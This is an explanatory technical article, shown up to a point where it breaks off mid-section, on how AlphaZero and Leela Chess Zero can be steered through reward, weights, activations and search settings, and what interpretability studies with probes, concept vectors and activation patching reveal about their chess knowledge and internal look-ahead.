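# Controllability of reinforcement-learning systems such as AlphaZero

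## How AlphaZero is trained and where it can be steered

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and then beat a champion program in each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 1,000 chess games against the engine Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

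No one shows the network good moves at any stage of training, and the finished network has no input for requests. Making AlphaZero play more cautiously or avoid a particular opening therefore requires changing the training, the network or the search around it. Questions about controllability include how well such changes work and how much they reduce playing strength.

AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning. A program acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the program to make well-scored behaviour more likely. The program chooses actions using a policy, a function that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. It also has a value estimate, which predicts the final outcome from a given position. In self-play, the program learns by playing copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and nobody has to supply games.

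### One training cycle

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position s and returns a policy p and a value estimate v. The policy gives a probability for every possible move. The value estimate is a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, start out random, so its play is random at first.

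Training then repeats a cycle that begins with the program playing a game against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search of 800 simulations, which are imagined continuations from the current position, and counts how many began with each legal move. Dividing these visit counts by their total gives a second list of probabilities, π, from which the program draws its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, from the perspective of the side whose turn it was in each position.

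Every position in the game now has two targets. The visit shares π become the target for p, because a move that holds up under lookahead is usually better than the network's first guess. The result z becomes the target for v. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to shrink the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights together. The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the outcome prediction. The term −π·log p multiplies each visit share by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and flips the sign; it is smallest when p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant c, and it discourages large weights. The adjusted network plays the next games, its search improves, and the targets improve with it.

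For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 such adjustments on batches of 4,096 positions. That took about nine hours and 44 million games.

The only judgement from outside the program is z, which records who won. A cautious win and a reckless win both count +1. The loss function has no term for style, so any style that appears is a by-product of winning, and there is no parameter in the formula that a person could adjust to get a different one.

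### How search treats a changed preference

AlphaZero picks moves by how often its search visits them, and it uses the network's probabilities only to guide that search. The obvious way to steer such a system is to change the network so that it gives a desired move a higher probability, but whether this works depends on the search.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, divides a simulation into four phases. Selection follows moves down the tree of positions already explored. Expansion adds a new position at the end of the path. Evaluation runs the network on that position. Backup carries the resulting value back along the path and updates the averages there. During selection, the search takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

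Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. P, called the prior, is the probability that the network's policy gives the move. n is the number of visits to this move, N is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second part (unrelated to the c in the loss). A move with a large P therefore gets an early bonus. Each visit to the move shrinks its bonus, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

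Take a position with two legal moves. The better one has Q = 0.5 and the worse one Q = 0.3. The trained network gives the better move a probability of 0.9 and the worse one 0.1. A person edits the network and swaps those figures, so the worse move now has 0.9. Set c to 1 and, for simplicity, hold the Q values still. Working through the rule gives these counts:

| Simulations | Visits to the better move | Visits to the worse move | Share of the better move |
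|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| 800 | 676 | 124 | 84.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,553 | 447 | 95.5% |

The edit succeeds completely on the raw network and in a very short search. The two moves have equal visits at about 60 simulations. By 800, the number AlphaZero used in training, the better move has more than five times as many visits as the worse one. AlphaZero played the most-visited move in its matches, so the edit would not change its choice after 800 simulations. The edit would still affect the visit counts, since the better move would have had about 98.5% of the visits without it.

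*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) explains why the visits drift back. It proves that AlphaZero's visit shares track the policy that maximises average Q minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is calculated by multiplying each option's probability under the first distribution by the logarithm of the ratio of its first probability to its second, then adding up the results. Identical distributions give zero. The weight on the penalty is c√N/(A + N), where c is a constant, N is the number of simulations and A is the number of legal moves. This weight falls roughly as one over the square root of N, so the network's preference has less influence as the search runs longer, whoever put that preference there.

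KL divergence also measures the size of an intervention as a single number. In the example, the divergence from the original policy to the edited one is 1.76 (using natural logarithms). After 800 simulations, the divergence between the two sets of visit shares is about 0.12, so search has reduced the difference by more than 90%.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the exact solution is essentially the policy at which all moves have equal search scores. In the table, both moves score 0.504 at 676 and 124 visits, because the worse move's larger bonus makes up for its lower value.

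AlphaZero's designers relied on this effect. To make self-play games more varied, they added random noise to the priors at the root, the position where the search begins. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor, noise made up a quarter of the root prior. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that the noise allows any move to be tried, while "the search may still overrule bad moves". A person's edit to the prior enters the same formula in the same place, so the search can overrule it too.

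The example assumes that the Q values are right, and steering might succeed where they are wrong. Q values come largely from the same network, whose value estimates v are averaged over the positions the search reaches. An edit that also raised v in positions after the worse move would therefore raise that move's Q. If that Q rose above 0.5, more search would strengthen the edit's effect. The rules supply the score directly only when simulations reach the end of a game.

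The search may take a long time to try a move with a very small prior. Grill and colleagues note that some actions need a large simulation budget before the search samples them even once. In AlphaGo Zero, an untried move starts with Q = 0. If the better move has a prior of one in a thousand and the first simulation goes to the worse move, then by the rule above the search would not try the better move until about 92,000 simulations had passed. If the prior were exactly zero, the search would never try it.

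Search reverses the edit only for the move being chosen, but further training can build the reversal into the network. The visit shares of 84.5% and 15.5% become the training target for a network that currently gives the two moves 10% and 90%. The policy term of the loss for that position is 1.96, compared with a minimum of 0.43 when the network matches the search. The optimiser reduces this term by adjusting the weights to give the better move a higher probability.

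### Where a person can intervene

Seven places in this machinery are open to change, at least in principle.

| Place | What a person would change | Access in the original system |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score at the end of the game | Developers, before training |
| Training games | The positions and moves the network learns from | Developers, before or during training |
| Weights | The numbers in the network that training sets | Developers |
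| Activations | The numbers the network computes while it processes one position | Developers |
| Inputs | The position and its history | Users can set the position |
| Search settings | Number of simulations, the constant c, randomness in the choice of move | Users can set the thinking time |
| Allowed moves | The list of moves the search may consider | The rules of the game set it |

Users had few ways to steer AlphaZero. In the published matches, the people running it chose the starting position, the time control, and minor settings such as when to resign. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders had no access to its weights or activations. Much of the later research instead uses similar open-source programs, chiefly Leela Chess Zero, which reimplemented AlphaZero's method for chess, and KataGo, which plays Go.

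AlphaZero's network has no input for requesting a style, a level of strength or a goal. For chess, its input consists of 119 grids of numbers. Of these, 112 record where the pieces stand and whether positions have repeated, over the last eight time steps. The other seven give the colour to move, the move count, castling rights and the count towards the fifty-move draw. The choice of game is not an input either. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. An input for requests could be added, but the network would have to learn from games in which that input carried information.

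Changing the reward has the deepest effect, because both the search and the training cycle work towards it. It requires the most compute, because the new reward only takes effect through new training. The desired behavior must also be expressed as a score, which is easy for "win by move 40 if possible" but much harder for "play like a patient human teacher."

Choosing the training games is a softer way to steer the system. In the AlphaGo Zero work, Silver and colleagues trained two copies of the same network design, one on self-play and the other on records of human games. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time and the self-play network 49.0%. Training on human games did shift behaviour towards human play, but the self-play version was beating the human-trained one within its first day of training.

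An edit to the weights lasts until someone reverses it or training resumes, but an edit to activations lasts for only one run of the network. A search runs the network again at each new position it adds to the tree, so a researcher can apply an activation edit only at the root or at every position. Editing only at the root changes the priors of the candidate moves, while editing at every position also changes thousands of value estimates and the opponent's predicted replies. The same edit can lead to quite different play depending on where the researcher applies it.

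Search settings determine how much these network edits affect play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses c to control this. At a given number of simulations, a very large c makes play follow the prior, and a c near zero makes it follow the highest Q. In the two-move example at 800 simulations, c would have to rise from 1 to about 3.5 for the edited preference to keep half of the visits. But the higher c would apply to every position the search visits, including those where the network's first guess is a blunder that lookahead would otherwise have caught.

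Developers normally keep c much lower. The version of the rule in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) replaces c with c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1)/c₂), which grows slowly with the number of visits. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652 for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. With those numbers the multiplier is still below 1.3 after 800 simulations.

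Restricting the list of allowed moves is the bluntest way to control AlphaZero and, for single moves, the most reliable. AlphaZero's chess policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves; the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero and rescales the rest. Anyone with access to that step could also remove a legal move, and the search could not restore it. Older Go programs similarly barred a player from filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero allowed even those moves. The method is limited because it bans individual moves, while people mostly want to control patterns across many moves. A ban also leaves the value estimate v out of date, because v was trained on games in which the banned move was available.

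### Tools for reading and editing activations

Researchers who work inside a trained network mostly rely on three tools.

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a property from the network's activations, such as whether the side to move is in check. If the probe predicts well on positions outside its training set, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it to choose a move.

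Activation patching tests whether the network's output depends on particular activations. Researchers run the network on two positions and copy selected activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's move probabilities shift towards those of the first, the copied activations help determine the move probabilities.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations each time it runs. A common way to compute one is to average the activations over situations with some property and subtract the average over situations without it. The weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the original behaviour.

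### What counts as control

Controllability is how far a permitted intervention can move a system's behaviour to a chosen target, and how much competence the system loses as a result. It depends on which interventions are permitted. A developer with unlimited retraining can get almost any behaviour that a reward can express, while a user with only a chessboard and a clock can get very little. Anyone making a claim about controllability therefore needs to specify which of the seven places is open to intervention.

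Applying the definition requires three measurements. One is the effect on the target behaviour, meaning how much more often the program does what the person wanted. A report of this effect should say whether search was running, because the network alone is a far weaker player than the full system people usually have in mind. In tests of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues gave the full system a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. The network alone, playing its most probable move without lookahead, reached 3,055.

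The second measurement is the loss of competence, in Elo points, games lost or tasks failed. Without it, a damaged network can be mistaken for a controlled one, because a network half broken by an edit will do many unusual things, perhaps including the desired one. Even mild interventions can reduce competence. When DeepMind added a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves, to stop games repeating against an opponent with a fixed opening book, its games became more varied but it lost more of them, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge.

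The third measurement is whether the effect holds in new situations, meaning positions, opponents or tasks that played no part in designing the intervention. The simplest way to make AlphaZero play a given opening is to set up the board with the opening already played. DeepMind did this with the 12 most popular human chess openings, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from all of them. This method does very well on the first two measurements, because it guarantees the target behaviour and AlphaZero still plays well. It does very poorly on the third, because the control ends with the last preset move and the next game from the normal starting position is unaffected.

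Researchers often describe a system that scores badly on these measurements as resisting control. The word means that the system's behaviour does not follow the intervention, and it implies no intention. In the two-move example, the edited preference fades because its bonus is divided by a growing count while the value difference between the moves stays at 0.2, and nothing in this calculation detects the edit.

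## Reading chess concepts out of AlphaZero

Steering AlphaZero by editing its network requires knowing which numbers to edit. The main body of the chess network has 20 layers. Each layer computes 256 activations for every square of the board, or 16,384 per layer, and none is labeled with what it represents. The training loss does not directly reward the network for representing king safety, pins or any other concept that chess players use.

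In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether chess concepts can be read from the network's activations. They found that many can, although the network never saw a human game. The team studied the network without search and did not change it or any of AlphaZero's moves.

### Fitting the probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, one concept equals 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts come from Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by combining separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features. The team wrote another 116, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

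They then took 100,000 games from a database of human chess. For the positions in these games they recorded the value of each concept and the network's activations. A probe for a concept is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with weights w chosen to minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the layer's activations, c is the true value of the concept and b is a constant. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. For yes-or-no concepts, the weighted sum first passes through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

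The λ term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues wanted a weak probe because a powerful one could compute the concept itself from the placement of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions and tested on 30,000 others. The score for most concepts is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. Yes-or-no concepts are scored on a similar scale, on which random guessing scores 0.

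The team fitted a new probe for every concept at every layer, and did this for networks saved at many points during a million-step training run. They also probed the raw input and a network with random weights. If a concept is much easier to read from the trained network than from either of these, training must have made the difference. As a further check, they fitted probes to random labels, and these scored zero everywhere.

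### When and where concepts become readable

For many concepts, probe scores stay low throughout the network until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. From then on, scores rise quickly across the first several layers and usually level off past layer 10. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that, from 64,000 steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's total score exceeds an r² of 0.75 after ten layers. A second training run gave very similar results.

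AlphaZero's play improved sharply in the same period. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games of a match against the version at 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared such games before he saw the other results. He judged that the 16,000-step version valued pieces only crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges. He thought the stronger version's main advantage in later matches was how well it evaluated king safety.

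Some concepts take more layers to compute. The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move keeps rising through all the layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead before any tree search begins.

In a well-trained network, the scores for other concepts, such as threats, material and imbalance (which rates unequal mixes of pieces), peak at an early layer and then drop sharply. Later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Either way, anyone editing the network's assessment of material would have to choose the layer carefully, and the last one would be a poor choice.

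The probes did worst on pawns. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop had a low score even at its best layer, and a few concepts scored near zero throughout. The cause may be the probe, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and a probe that can use only a few activations may miss many of them. The same limit could explain why the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for threats less accurately than specific threats such as the capture of a queen.

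McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the total-score probe had the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a capture that is about to happen, because its search automatically looks deeper during exchanges. AlphaZero's search doesn't, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe seems to have read AlphaZero correctly and differed from Stockfish because the two programs evaluate such positions differently.

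### A readable concept may go unused

Piece counts are the simplest example of information that a probe can recover even from a network that makes no sensible use of it. A probe can recover each side's count from every layer at every stage of training, including from a network with random weights, where the count simply passes through from the input.

Training does not remove the problem. Suppose that two activations, a and b, both rise whenever a king is exposed, but the rest of the network uses only a. A probe that relies on b will detect exposed kings as accurately as one that relies on a, but editing b will not change the network's moves. The network may also track something that only tends to accompany the concept. Testing on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there.

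To get closer to finding out whether AlphaZero uses these concepts, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value estimate from them. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values in chess textbooks after 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader scores, material became a significant predictor by 2,000 steps, but king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

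Probes could read imbalance from early layers, but its weight ended at approximately zero, making it the study's best example of a concept that is present but seems to play no direct part in evaluating the position. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is still correlational. A concept can predict the value estimate well just because it correlates with whatever the network actually uses.

Separately trained networks can apparently develop similar concepts and still settle on different moves, at least where the choice hardly affects the result. This is another reason not to treat a list of readable concepts as an account of behaviour. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many strong players consider equally good. Of four separately trained networks, two gave about 90% probability to one reply and two gave nearly as much to the other.

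Showing that the network uses a concept requires an intervention. One option is to change the position, but chess concepts are hard to vary one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from an attacking piece, moving the queen away from capture puts the king in check, which changes another concept. The other option is to change the activations that the probe reads and see what happens in later layers. McGrath and colleagues did not try this, and they warn that it could push the network into states it never reached in training, where the output might be incoherent.

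### Looking for structure without labels

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought to define. To look beyond their own list, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the 256 activations at each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called factors, in non-negative amounts. The method does not use predefined meanings for the factors. The team computed 36 factors for each layer, 720 in all, and then tried to interpret them by looking at the squares where each one was active.

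Some of the factors were clear. One group traces the diagonal moves available to a player. These reach at most three squares in the first layer and get longer in later layers, which fits the network's design, because each step of computation combines information only from neighbouring squares. A factor in layer 3 appears to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves, such as taking an undefended queen.

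Most of the factors in later layers remain unexplained. These layers come just before the network's outputs, and by then many human concepts have stopped getting easier to read. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select the move or compute features outside their list of concepts. Their methods therefore make the first half of the network considerably easier to understand than the second.

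The preprint also tracks individual activations through the layers by measuring which pieces on which squares tend to occur with them in 1.4 million positions. One activation tied to the central square e4 responds to opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. Another responds to an enemy bishop in the first layer but to a knight attacking e4 by the last, so a label that fits an activation in one layer may be wrong a few layers later.

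### Finding new concepts through the search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that human players don't already have. No one can label examples of an unknown idea, so they compared lines of play from AlphaZero's search. When AlphaZero chooses a move, the search tree contains the continuation it preferred and many it rejected. If a strategic idea lies behind the choice, it should be more present in the positions of the preferred line than in those of the rejected lines.

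A concept is then a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying v by the activations and adding up the products measures how strongly the concept is present. The method looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step of the two lines, where z⁺ are the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ those in the rejected one. An all-zero v would satisfy this inequality as it stands, so in practice the difference has to exceed some positive margin. The problem is convex, which means that any solution that can't be improved by small changes is also the best overall.

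In a simple example, a layer has only two activations. At the first step, the preferred line exceeds the rejected one by 2 on the first activation and by 1 on the second. At the next step, the differences are 1 and −0.5. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (1, 0). This gives no weight to the second activation, which was higher in the preferred line at one step and lower at the other.

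In the real network, many possible answers fit a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branch off at later moves, and ignored pairs whose two lines the search rated about equally. They also reversed the inequality to find ideas that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

The researchers worked mainly in the last layer of the network's main body and in a layer that leads to the policy. To choose these layers, they fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the last main layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The gap is only about 5%, and such directions are a rough stand-in for concepts. But the raw positions showed no such gap, so it is unlikely to come from AlphaZero's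 games having more varied positions.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The search for vectors produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by testing whether a weaker network, the student, could learn each concept. For each candidate, they collected positions that satisfy its inequalities, which they call prototypes. The student was a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training whose top move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to reduce the KL divergence between its policy and the final network's, then tested it on the rest.

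Students learned these positions faster from prototypes than from other positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter, for novelty, tests whether a concept vector can be rebuilt more accurately from the directions found in AlphaZero's games than from those found in human games. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better regardless of how many were used, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

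"Novel" here means only that a vector fits the activations from grandmaster games less well than those from AlphaZero's games. A strong player may still know the idea but rarely have had a chance to use it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. All were current or former world champions, from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each first solved a set of puzzles made from prototypes, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

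| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Across the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and worsened for two.

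Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.12. This standard error looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles and scores fell on two concepts, so the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, but it is much less precise than reported.

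The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the study may simply have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate this priming from learning a particular concept, but all four players studied concept puzzles. They call the result a proof of concept.

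One concept shows how much remains unexplained. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then moved it back. The weakness later justified giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero used different manoeuvres, and its plan included sacrificing a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before training and two afterwards.

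The paper describes the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, but acknowledges that what unites the examples is not obvious. The method found a direction in the network and a set of positions that share it, but could not name the concept. People may be able to learn from such a concept, but it would be difficult to use as a control because someone who strengthened it would not know what they were asking for.

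### From reading to steering

Retraining changed how the student networks played, but only by moving them towards choices that the finished AlphaZero already made. Further self-play would probably have taught them the same choices, so the result doesn't show that a person could teach AlphaZero a preference that self-play would not produce.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) also intervened directly on a trained network. They amplified concept vectors in its activations while it processed strategic puzzles, much like applying a steering vector, and its preferred moves changed. This is better evidence that the network uses the concepts than any probe score, because changing the activations changed the moves. The preprint gives the size of the effect only in a chart.

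The test ran without search, so it doesn't show whether the full program would have played differently. That may depend on which layer is edited. An edit in the policy's own branch changes only the prior, and the search can override it, as it did in the two-move example. An edit in the last shared layer also affects the value estimate, so it could change the Q values that the search relies on.

The unsupervised method is also limited by how it finds its vectors. It derives each one by comparing a line that the search preferred with a line that it rejected, so the vectors should be most useful for strengthening plans that AlphaZero already favours in some positions. Steering it towards something the search does not select for, such as a more cautious style at the same strength, would need labelled examples or a different kind of comparison.

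## Leela Chess Zero: solutions found and then overridden

Since 2018, volunteers have been building Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Their computers play the training games, and anyone can download the networks, change an activation and see which move results.

Three studies have examined the same Leela network. It is a transformer, like most language models, with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all the lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between the lists. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention weight that sets how much one square draws from the other, so each head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, attention weights.

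This network's developers trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played with search, rather than on its own games. The training targets were the same kind as AlphaZero's.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that chooses a move in a single pass may rely on patterns in the current position, and it may also work out future moves internally, without the tree search that normally surrounds it. Researchers have found such internal planning in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela for it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

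The researchers used puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best line for both sides. The team discarded puzzles that the full-size Leela network failed. It also discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple patterns may be enough for them. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook's move is the third in the line, counting Black's reply.

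If the network works out the rook move in advance, it has to store information about that move somewhere. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the information would be on the square where the piece lands, here h4, and tested this with activation patching. They slightly altered the position in each puzzle, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected the full-size network's preferred move but barely affected the smaller network. Then they copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

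They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55.

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), appears to carry this information back to the present move. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

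Other heads, whose weights follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, seem to help calculate the consequences of the third move. The team blocked only the heads that matched the piece making that move from passing on information from its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose line continued beyond the third move.

The team also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands, given where the first one lands. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The AlphaZero concept probes did not show whether the network used the information they detected. Here, the patching and head experiments changed the same information that the probe detected, and the network's output changed as a result.

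These puzzles were specially selected, so we can't infer from the results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

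*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines both longer lines and alternative ones. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe could predict it only with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network. L12H12 carried information back from these later moves too, most strongly when the opponent had just captured on the square the player moved to. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines and in positions that did not lead to checkmate.

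To study alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about 50%. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which suggests that the network evaluates both lines by their later moves. Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Either way, the finding is useful for editing the network, because activations tied to a future move affect the choice of the current move.

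### Reading a move at every layer

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved, which excluded cases where look-ahead works but the network still gives the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, searched for such cases by reading off the network's preferred move at every layer.

The policy head, the part of the network that turns activations into move probabilities, normally receives only the last layer's activations. To read an earlier layer, such as layer 9, Sandmann and colleagues run the network up to that layer and set everything that later layers would add to zero. They keep the later layers' rescaling because the policy head expects rescaled input. The head then gives the move probabilities implied by the computation so far. This version of the logit lens technique needs no extra training, which helps because a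 readout trained to reproduce the final answer would tend to hide any difference between that answer and the earlier layer's.

In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight with check. The raw input favours queen moves, and the first few layers favour captures. Layers 9 and 10 give nearly half the probability to a queen check that simply loses the queen. Layer 12 gives 52% to a quiet rook move, and the final output gives 88% to the knight sacrifice.

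In a chess tournament between the layers' readouts, with each playing its most probable move, the policy read from the raw input had an Elo rating of 351. The rating was 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, and the complete network reached 2,268. Layer 13 is the second to last (numbering starts at 0), so the final layer alone adds about 600 points.

### Forgotten puzzles

The correct move sometimes ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call chess positions where this happens "forgotten puzzles".

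To collect forgotten puzzles, they applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's remaining moves once the correct first move is on the board. This leaves positions where the network can follow the winning line but does not start it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while the same difficulty filters gave 23,601 solved ones. They also found forgotten puzzles in each of the four other Leela networks they examined.

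In the filtered set, 87.3% of the missed solutions involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters begin with a check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network's final choice is a quiet move instead. Nearly half the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the player.

An intermediate layer could find such moves without looking ahead. The early layers favour captures, and many of the solutions are captures, so some of the matches may be coincidence. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

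The pattern was the same as on solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for patching, the third move's landing square mattered more than 95% of random squares did. Probes predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten set, so part of the accuracy gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

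The most direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Setting the single look-ahead weight in L12H12 to zero displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised that figure to 44.4%. Zeroing all of L12H12's other weights instead displaced the correct move in only 9.8%.

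Look-ahead therefore contributes to many of these intermediate solutions, though the test does not show this for every puzzle. Where cutting the weights changed nothing, the information may have taken another route, as Sandmann and colleagues suggest, or a general preference for checks and captures may have been enough to solve the puzzle.

### The late shift towards safe moves

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step. The only remaining computation, a feed-forward step that processes each square separately, then lowers the move's rank.

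To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which chess concepts each layer's preferred moves promote. They took the concepts from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. For a concept c, a position s and the position s′ after a move m, they computed

Δc = sum over all legal moves m of π(m)·(c(s′) − c(s))

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. The result is the average change in the concept if the layer's policy picked the move.

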